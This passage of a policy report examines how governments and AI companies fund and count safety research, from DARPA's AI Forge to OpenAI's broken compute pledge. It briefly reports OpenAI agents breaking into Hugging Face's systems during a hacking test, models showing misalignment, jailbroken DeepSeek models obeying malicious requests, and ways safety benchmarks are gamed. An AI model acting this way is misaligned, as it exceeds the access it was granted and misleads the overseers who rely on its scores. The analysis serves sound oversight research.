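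Universities do the research, a nonprofit called Riverside Research handles the applications and contracts, and a Governing Council picks the winners. Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects would receive $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. None of these documents includes a total budget. Ten projects at the cap would cost $15 million, about as much as CAISI has for the year.

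On 26 August 2026, the GovSignals page listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. By 25 November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* had a second set of challenges, with a fourth field called AI assurance, but no awards. The page still listed a schedule as due on 23 October, so it may have been out of date, and DARPA could have signed contracts that the site didn't show. Sixteen months after the White House published the plan, the item had visibly produced a research agenda and a competition but no research findings.

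The Genesis Mission moved faster. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the Department of Energy has awarded $159 million to twelve of the mission's larger projects. The average of $13.25 million is almost nine times the cap for an AI Forge project. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Genesis projects may run longer and some involve expensive laboratory equipment. But the Genesis Mission had an executive order, a central place in the 2028 memo and a department with its own supercomputers, while the interpretability item had one paragraph in a plan.

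There is less public record of the item's other two actions. NSF asked for comments on a new national AI research strategy in April 2025, before the Action Plan existed, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee reported no later step. The committee doesn't mention the planned hackathon in its summary of the item.

### What a grant can make a researcher do

The government has the most control once a university accepts a grant. An AI Forge team must address one named challenge, and its leader must spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the project. The team must also demonstrate its results to the Governing Council at the end. Teams are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which would let companies use it for free.

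An agency can also pay in instalments. The Pentagon is giving twenty university teams about $7.5 million each over five years for basic research, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that continued funding depends on research progress and on Congress providing the money. Federal grant rules go further and let an agency end an award that no longer fits its priorities. NSF used this power in the spring of 2025 to cancel more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. The cancellations changed what those researchers worked on, but stopping a project is much easier than getting good research done.

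In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even a short distance from their existing work, but that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost because they attracted more productive scientists.

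If changing fields is hard, many applicants will already be doing similar work. Some will report existing or unrelated work as safety research to qualify, which is called *relabelling*. A group that studies how language models solve mathematics problems could describe much of the same work as interpretability. The important measure for policy is *additionality*, the part of reported safety research that would not have happened without the policy. Suppose AI Forge funds ten teams, and six of them would have done nearly the same work with other money. The government has then paid for ten projects, but only four are additional. Short grants probably make this worse, because a team with only twelve months has little time to learn a new field.

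### The Wilson Center's audit of the plan

The fullest public check on the whole plan is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Its staff reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations and credited only progress they could verify from public evidence. As of 27 August 2026, they found that agencies had completed seven recommendations, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. They could not verify progress on the remaining 33.

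Of the 103 recommendations, 61, or 59 per cent, had been at least partly carried out, which looks fairly good for a plan with no penalties. But the Wilson Center counted a recommendation as complete when an agency had produced a "public administrative output", such as a guideline or a purchasing system, without requiring evidence that the output had worked. The federal purchasing agency, for example, set up tools to help other agencies buy AI, but congressional auditors found that four agencies, including that one, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

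The Wilson Center found that departments had made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. They had made less progress where success depended on construction, money from Congress, cooperation among several agencies, or the agreement of companies. Safety research depends on at least two of these. The plan's proposed DNA-screening condition on research grants has made little visible progress. A 2024 framework already covers federally funded life sciences, but the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement mechanisms the plan called for.

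The audit doesn't discuss AI Forge or the interpretability item. By its standards the item would probably count as partly implemented, because the programme exists and its guide is public. The 33 unverifiable recommendations need similar care, since intelligence agencies may have carried out some of them in secret. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations, which would make it easier to see which agencies had ignored the plan.

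### A new government can reverse the request

Research on a hard problem can take ten years, which is longer than a president's four-year term. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, and the institute recruited companies and universities into a research consortium. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent these partners a new cooperation agreement. The new agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from them, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Agreements of this type cannot carry federal money to partners, so a university lab with other funding could continue its old work, though that work would no longer help NIST.

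In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it CAISI. The Action Plan then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. By November 2026 the centre had a new name, which the AI Forge site gave as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

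CAISI's work changed less than the names. Transformer's sources say it has continued to test frontier models and do research much as it did under Biden, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. But the White House could intervene whenever it liked. In April 2026, it removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, although the Wilson Center could still cite several published evaluations of Chinese models in August.

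### Britain hired its own researchers

The British government employs researchers directly through its AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When ministers want a question studied, the institute can assign its own staff without waiting for a university to apply for funding. The institute has put its budget at £66 million a year, and Transformer calculates that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

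There is some evidence that this works. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose what to include and CAISI may report its findings privately. The British institute has no power to make a company fix anything.

The institute also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, partly with money from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. That is a much quicker start than AI Forge has made. Ministers added £120 million to the British effort in October 2026.

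British ministers have less say over ordinary research grants. Under the Haldane principle, they may decide how much to spend and set broad priorities, but experts should choose between individual proposals on their merits. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, the main public funding body. A minister could therefore ask for more alignment research, but should not pick which laboratory gets the grant. This duty doesn't cover grants from the AI Security Institute, which is part of a ministry. In August 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered US agencies to have political appointees review new grants.

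The Haldane principle protects researchers from a minister's favouritism, but it probably also makes a steer less precise. If reviewers think the best proposals are in another part of AI, the money will tend to go there unless ministers have reserved it for safety. The principle also does not stop a government from changing its priorities. In February 2025, without a change of government, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

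### China ties its plans to standards and contracts

The Chinese government can repeat the same priority in a national plan, grants, technical standards and public contracts, so a company that ignores it in one place will meet it again in another. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found evidence that this changes what companies make. Among Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts, those whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to develop more commercial software than those whose contracts gave them less. In this case, the state steered private research towards facial recognition rather than safety.

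For AI safety, the standards seem to matter more. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document for generative AI services. The committee listed 31 kinds of risk and told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing their models. The document was not formally a law, but officials used it when deciding whether to register a service for public release, so a company that wanted to launch a chatbot had to take it seriously. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

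The companies did the work that officials checked, and much of it was political. The first group of risks in the document is content that violates "core socialist values". In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, and it tested only one Chinese company's models. Even so, the gap suggests that developers can pass China's registration tests without solving the problems that most safety researchers worry about. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the Chinese state's spending on those problems.

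### Which research public money could move

Public money probably adds the most where companies have little reason to spend their own. When the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed its interpretability item but wanted agencies to include security and reliability work that industry neglects, such as research on interactions between multiple AI agents. AI Forge's first list of challenges included one on defending groups of agents when an attacker has taken over some of them, but the second list has no separate challenge on the subject.

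O'Brien and colleagues had tried to rank the options earlier in 2025, in *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*. They asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, such as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce a significant advance. Areas near the top of the combined ranking included the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, tests of whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and tests for deception.

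The tractability question is useful for a government because it concerns $10 million, an amount a government could easily find and less than the cost of seven AI Forge projects at the first-round cap. But small differences in rank mean very little, because there were so many areas and only 53 respondents, each of whom knew only some of the areas well. The specialists may also have favoured their own fields.

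Neither question addresses additionality, which is whether public money funds research that would not otherwise happen. Frontier companies already test whether their models could help with weapons, partly because of the laws in the previous section, so a public grant for those tests might replace private money. Multi-agent failures are a better candidate for public funding, since they can involve systems from several companies and no single company has much reason to pay for studying them. Shared methods for detecting deception are another, because a company that publishes a better test helps its competitors.

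## Have AI companies kept their promises to do safety research?

Much safety research needs access to the most advanced AI models, which companies own. Since 2023, governments have asked these companies to promise to do such research themselves. None of the promises sets an amount, so a company can keep them with very little effort. In 2023 OpenAI voluntarily pledged a fifth of its computing power, but people who worked there say it never provided close to that much. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in the second half of 2026 to work on safety, but OpenAI, at least, was reacting to an accident and alarming test results rather than keeping a promise to a government.

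### What governments asked for

The Biden White House negotiated the first set of promises in July 2023. Seven companies signed that month, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. In the seventh of the eight commitments, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and several other things, such as protecting children. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. None of the laws in Europe, California, New York or Illinois requires research, so that promise presumably still stands.

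The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima process. The eighth of its eleven actions is to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks", and to prioritise investment in ways of reducing them. The text explaining this action covers privacy, intellectual property and disinformation as well as safety, so a company could cite a project on copyright as evidence that it had complied.

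In May 2024, Britain and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. Most of the text is about managing risk. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised "to prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems" and to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks.

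President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The terms that news agencies reported cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee could ask for more safety research, but none of these terms commits the companies to doing it.

| Promise | Words on research | Amount | Date | Checker |
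|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "advancing AI safety research" | None | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" | None | None | The OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "prioritize research on societal risks" | None | None for research; February 2025 for safety frameworks | None |
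| White House Accord, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Outside auditor, for internal controls |

A promise to "prioritise" safety research is almost impossible to break, because a company that gives safety 2 per cent of its computing power can say it prioritised safety over every project that got 1 per cent.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. This was their only promise that outsiders could check. In March 2025, when twenty companies had signed, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve published frameworks. That's a mediocre result, but anyone could list the companies that had missed the deadline, which nobody could do for the research promise.

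### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on any of these promises. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded directly from the White House text. The researchers looked for documents that each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 per cent) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

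The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). None of the other ten companies scored above 54 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

The top six companies all signed in the first round and were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better than later signatories' practices did. If so, the scores mostly show which companies were already doing what the White House wanted, and the commitments may have changed very little.

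Some of the scores are also too generous. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but many passed because they don't make models that produce either. Four of the 30 indicators cover this labelling, so a company could gain up to 13 percentage points for a promise that didn't apply to it.

One indicator is whether the company advances AI safety research. Wang and colleagues list the seven indicators that at least 14 of the 16 companies met and the five that at most three met. Safety research is on neither list, so between four and 13 companies met that indicator. OpenAI was one of them, because safety research isn't among the five indicators that Wang and colleagues say it failed.

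OpenAI's pass shows the method's limits. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had dissolved the team it created to work on its hardest safety problem, after reportedly refusing it computing power. That could not lower the score, because the researchers used only what companies disclosed and left out news reports and leaks. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was doing something contradictory. The first rule was reasonable because it treated all 16 companies alike, and the second because the research commitment is too vague to support a stricter standard. The researchers questioned whether promises this broad mean anything.

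A zero is just as hard to interpret. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company with no public evidence may still have done the work. Eleven companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and some of them may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only 17 fits its other figures.)

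So public documents can show that a company does some safety research, but not how much it does, whether the amount has gone up, or whether it would have done the same without the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, for example six months after making it, and make clear what they changed because of it. Someone would still have to check those claims.

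### Asking the companies

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done. All except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more evidence of investment in safety research than of progress on sharing information or public reporting. The replies were brief, and the companies chose what to include.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more formal version for the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025 it has invited developers to fill in a questionnaire and published their answers. The first 20 organisations had answered by that spring, and *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) summarises their answers without scoring them.

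In the questionnaire's section on research and investment, the OECD asks how an organisation advances research on safety, robustness and interpretability, but doesn't ask for the budget, number of staff or share of computing power devoted to it. A company can answer in full by describing its best projects. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, so the only risk in exaggerating is that a journalist or a former employee will contradict the company. Still, the answers are public and follow a common format, which makes them easier to compare than the scattered documents that Wang and colleagues had to search for. The G7 could make the answers much more useful by adding a question about the amounts spent on this research, in money, staff and computing power.

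### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments, OpenAI made a much more precise promise. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and a senior researcher, Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. "Compute" means computing power, and safety researchers need a lot of it because they have to train and run large models to test their ideas.

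The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the main account of what went wrong, is based on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. It got an ordinary share of OpenAI's quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

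Leike complained publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Another report, relayed by OODA Loop, quotes a person from the team who described the same refusals, though that person may also have been one of Kahn's sources. Most of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The team then had nobody senior enough to argue for its share of compute. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

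The promise had a number in it, but OpenAI never explained how to calculate it. One of Kahn's sources said that the team didn't know whether it was due 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the end. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing a year. The team could then have expected any of these:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
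|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 per cent each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 |

The claim that the team got far less than 20 per cent is well supported, but the exact share depends on one magazine's reporting. Accounts of the case often give the share as only 1 to 2 per cent. The newsletter Tech Brew attributes this figure to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which also reported that the team got the oldest hardware. Kahn's 2024 article contains the same numbers, but only as an example of how OpenAI might have spread out the promise, as in the last row of the table, so it is not a second source for the figure.

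One could argue, at a stretch, that providing 1 or 2 per cent in the first year broke no promise because OpenAI still had three years to provide the rest, but it disbanded the team instead.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said at the time it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm, where they would no longer be isolated. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and they emphasised rigorous testing. There is a reasonable case for the reorganisation, since safety researchers who work alongside the people training the models may have more influence. But it also makes the 20 per cent impossible to track, because the safety work no longer has its own team or budget.

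Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. Critics objected that nearly everyone, including people close to OpenAI, had understood the promise to be for Superalignment. OpenAI's new reading made the promise much easier to keep, because product testing and filters could now count towards it.

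No outside body had the right to see how OpenAI allocated its chips. The public found out only because insiders took the risk of talking. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that allowed it to take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork.

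### OpenAI's change of direction in 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI still seemed to be moving away from open-ended research. Ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those who didn't work on language models often got too few or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term research still had most of OpenAI's compute. Neither Chen nor the employees gave figures for safety research.

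That summer OpenAI changed course and slowed its model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. In July, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, early results suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it ten days after the announcement.

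Altman told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had also "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems that monitor its models (quoted on the blog thezvi). According to The Deep View, the shift he described also included a significant number of researchers. In September, *MIT Technology Review* put the shift at 5 to 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing power.

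Five per cent of OpenAI's compute today is almost certainly more than the 20 per cent it promised in 2023. That promise covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its total has almost certainly grown more than fourfold since then. OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the promise, which it reads as applying to the whole company. On that reading, it could still claim to have kept the promise, even though it disbanded the team about three years before the deadline.

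The shift may not all be research, since monitoring a model for bad behaviour is mostly risk mitigation. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. If a quarter of the company's computing were monitored this way, the overhead would be 5 per cent of the total, and OpenAI could report a 5 per cent shift to safety without starting any research projects. The monitoring may well be more useful than the research in the short run, since it could stop the next break-in, but it won't necessarily show why the models misbehave.

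In the week after OpenAI put Astra under tighter security, the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The restriction held back one risky model for a while, but about 85 per cent of the freed chips went to other models. The percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the comparison and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The article doesn't show how much of the other models' new work was on safety.

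### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but by 30 November it had changed its mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and promised to extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic reportedly also moved staff to this work, but the Associated Press report carried by WPXI doesn't include the number of people or the amount of compute.

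Unlike OpenAI in 2023, Amodei named a date, so in January people can ask him what Anthropic did in the meantime. But he also chose the standard himself. "Satisfied" is no more precise than the "adequate" measures in the EU's Article 55, and no regulator will decide whether Anthropic has met it.

### Why the companies moved

The case that incidents led companies to act is strongest at OpenAI. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its models from running code, weeks before it announced a wider slowdown. According to The Deep View, Altman told *TIME* that no single event was responsible for the slowdown, which was still a reaction to how the models behaved: he said OpenAI's most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected.

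Public pressure probably mattered less. A week before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of the large AI companies to demand a halt, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report that draws on the *Guardian*. OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls by then, so the letter can't have prompted that, though it may have made a public announcement more attractive.

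Staff can push a company towards safety, but the record is mixed. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a few hundred people in the industry are very hard to replace. But in 2024 OpenAI lost Sutskever, Leike and at least six other safety researchers within months, and didn't rebuild their team.

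The effect of expected laws is the hardest to judge. The European Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI doesn't mention it among its reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". He also called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Amodei proposed legislation in his November essay. Companies that expect rules have a reason to show good behaviour while legislators are writing them, but Pachocki and Amodei may also believe what they wrote.

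Amodei said that no specific incident lay behind Anthropic's delay, but it followed several months of bad news, including Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications in October. METR had also reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

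None of the companies' explanations mentions the promises made in Washington, Hiroshima or Seoul. The promises may still have had some influence by helping to make safety teams a normal part of an AI company. But the three earlier sets of promises had been in place for two years or more when OpenAI made its big shift, which came within weeks of a break-in.

### What an outsider can confirm

Outsiders can confirm very little of this. They can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts training one, so they cannot tell whether a six-week delay was for safety or because the company was waiting for chips. The Insider reports that OpenAI would not say when its slowdown had begun or when it would end. OpenAI supplied the figures for Astra's chips and for the cost of monitoring, and no independent body has published a check of either.

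METR's work at Anthropic shows that better evidence is possible. The company invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, and they produced an estimate of how fast it was improving its models, which Anthropic's critics could use against it. Researchers with the same access could ask how much compute the company used for alignment last quarter, how much of that went to monitoring, and how much it had used for alignment a year earlier.

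Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, doubts that they are fully keeping this promise. He thinks letting evaluators in is useful, but that protecting trade secrets has made full access expensive and annoying for the companies. The companies still decide what the evaluators can see, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

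## Why is a steer on private research hard to enforce?

Governments could make their requests less vague by naming an amount, such as asking every frontier developer to spend 10 per cent of its research budget on safety. They would still have to decide which projects count, check figures that only the company holds, and work out how much of the research would have happened anyway. A fine for missing the target would make the steer a binding requirement, but it wouldn't solve these problems. Companies would have a stronger reason to report 10 per cent, but they could do that without doing more safety research.

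### Much safety research also improves the product

Some research makes systems both safer and more capable, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes, so companies would do it even if nobody asked. "Safety" also has no settled meaning. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the example of the International AI Safety Report, which includes preventing malicious use, although the field began with controlling future, much more capable systems. A ministry that wanted research on controlling such systems might receive a report on stopping fraudsters from using a chatbot, and the company could fairly argue that it had complied.

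*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far common measures of safety differ from measures of general ability. It scored 26 chat models on 12 capability *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. It combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, using the weighting that produced the largest differences between models. That score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in results between the models.

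Next, they ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks and compared each ranking with the capability ranking. Their measure, the Spearman correlation, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In these results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
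|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked capability more closely than a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and to the computing power used in training. A company can improve its results on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.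 The negative correlations suggest that ordinary progress made some problems worse.

These results are about benchmarks, and research that uses a bad benchmark can still be useful. A team might test a new way of supervising AI models on a difficult science quiz, and the method could be valuable even though bigger models do better on the quiz anyway. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, so their results provide little evidence about the interpretability research that the White House asked for.

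Later work mostly supports them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. The clearest exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones. When companies release a new model, the only bias result they publish is often accuracy on a test called BBQ. In this study, BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests.

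Some safety scores are also easy to game. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. If a ministry rewarded this score, the makers of those five would have a reason to make their models answer "unsafe" every time instead of judging each record.

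Arbel (2026), a law professor, accepts in *Catalytic Regulation* that the definition problem is real but thinks governments can manage it. He wants tax subsidies for safety research, with attestation and audits to check the claims. He argues that companies already spend so much on capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense. That is a good answer to the worry about diverted money, but a company can also claim the subsidy for work it was already doing, which requires no such scheme.

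Governments can ask for safety research as a distinct kind of work, even if people dispute whether some projects count. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes capability and safety as only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than one would expect from general improvement.

### Four ways to count safety research

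Spending is the most obvious measure of a company's safety research, but companies rarely publish it. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its public share sale didn't include its spending on safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making systems powerful as in making them safe. That range is too wide to show whether a company has met a target. Companies can also inflate the figure by charging part of their rent, management and shared software to the safety budget.

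Counting staff avoids some of those accounting choices. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But a company can change people's job titles overnight, and a headcount doesn't show whether researchers have enough computing power to do useful work. A lack of computing power was the main complaint of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

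A company's total computing use is harder to fake, but its breakdown by category is not. Anthropic said that safety took 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026. That week, the share was 12 per cent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Both figures may be correct, and a company could choose to publicise the larger one. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the 6 per cent relies on "best-effort" labels. A single week is also a weak basis for an annual figure, since one large training run could change the percentage a lot.

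Papers are the easiest to count because they are public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 safety papers from three leading developers between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 255 (about 20 per cent) were on safety and reliability. These totals cover different periods and use different definitions, so they can't show a trend. The first total also leaves out unpublished research, and a company could raise either count by splitting one project into three papers.

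Even counts made by the same method can mislead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort companies' research by title. It compares Google DeepMind's index of papers with posts on the OpenAI and Anthropic websites, and warns readers to discount the difference because companies choose what to put on their front pages.

### How a company can meet a target by relabelling

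A simple model shows what happens when a government sets a target and a company can relabel. The company's reported safety spending *R* is the sum of its genuine safety spending *G* and its relabelled spending *L*:

*R* = *G* + *L*

To reach the target, the company can relabel existing work as safety research or divert money from other projects. Relabelling costs very little at first, because some projects already look like safety research, but it costs more as the claims become harder to defend. Diverting a dollar from another project costs the company the profit it would have earned there. The company will therefore relabel until relabelling another dollar would cost as much as diverting one, and then divert the rest.

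A hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on research and development, including $200 million on genuine safety research. The government asks it to spend 10 per cent, or $1 billion, on safety research. The company also does $500 million of ordinary product testing, which it can relabel as safety research for 2 cents per dollar in paperwork. Diverting a dollar to genuine safety research costs it 30 cents in lost profit, and relabelling anything beyond the product testing would cost more than 30 cents per dollar.

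| Millions of dollars | Before the target | After the target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
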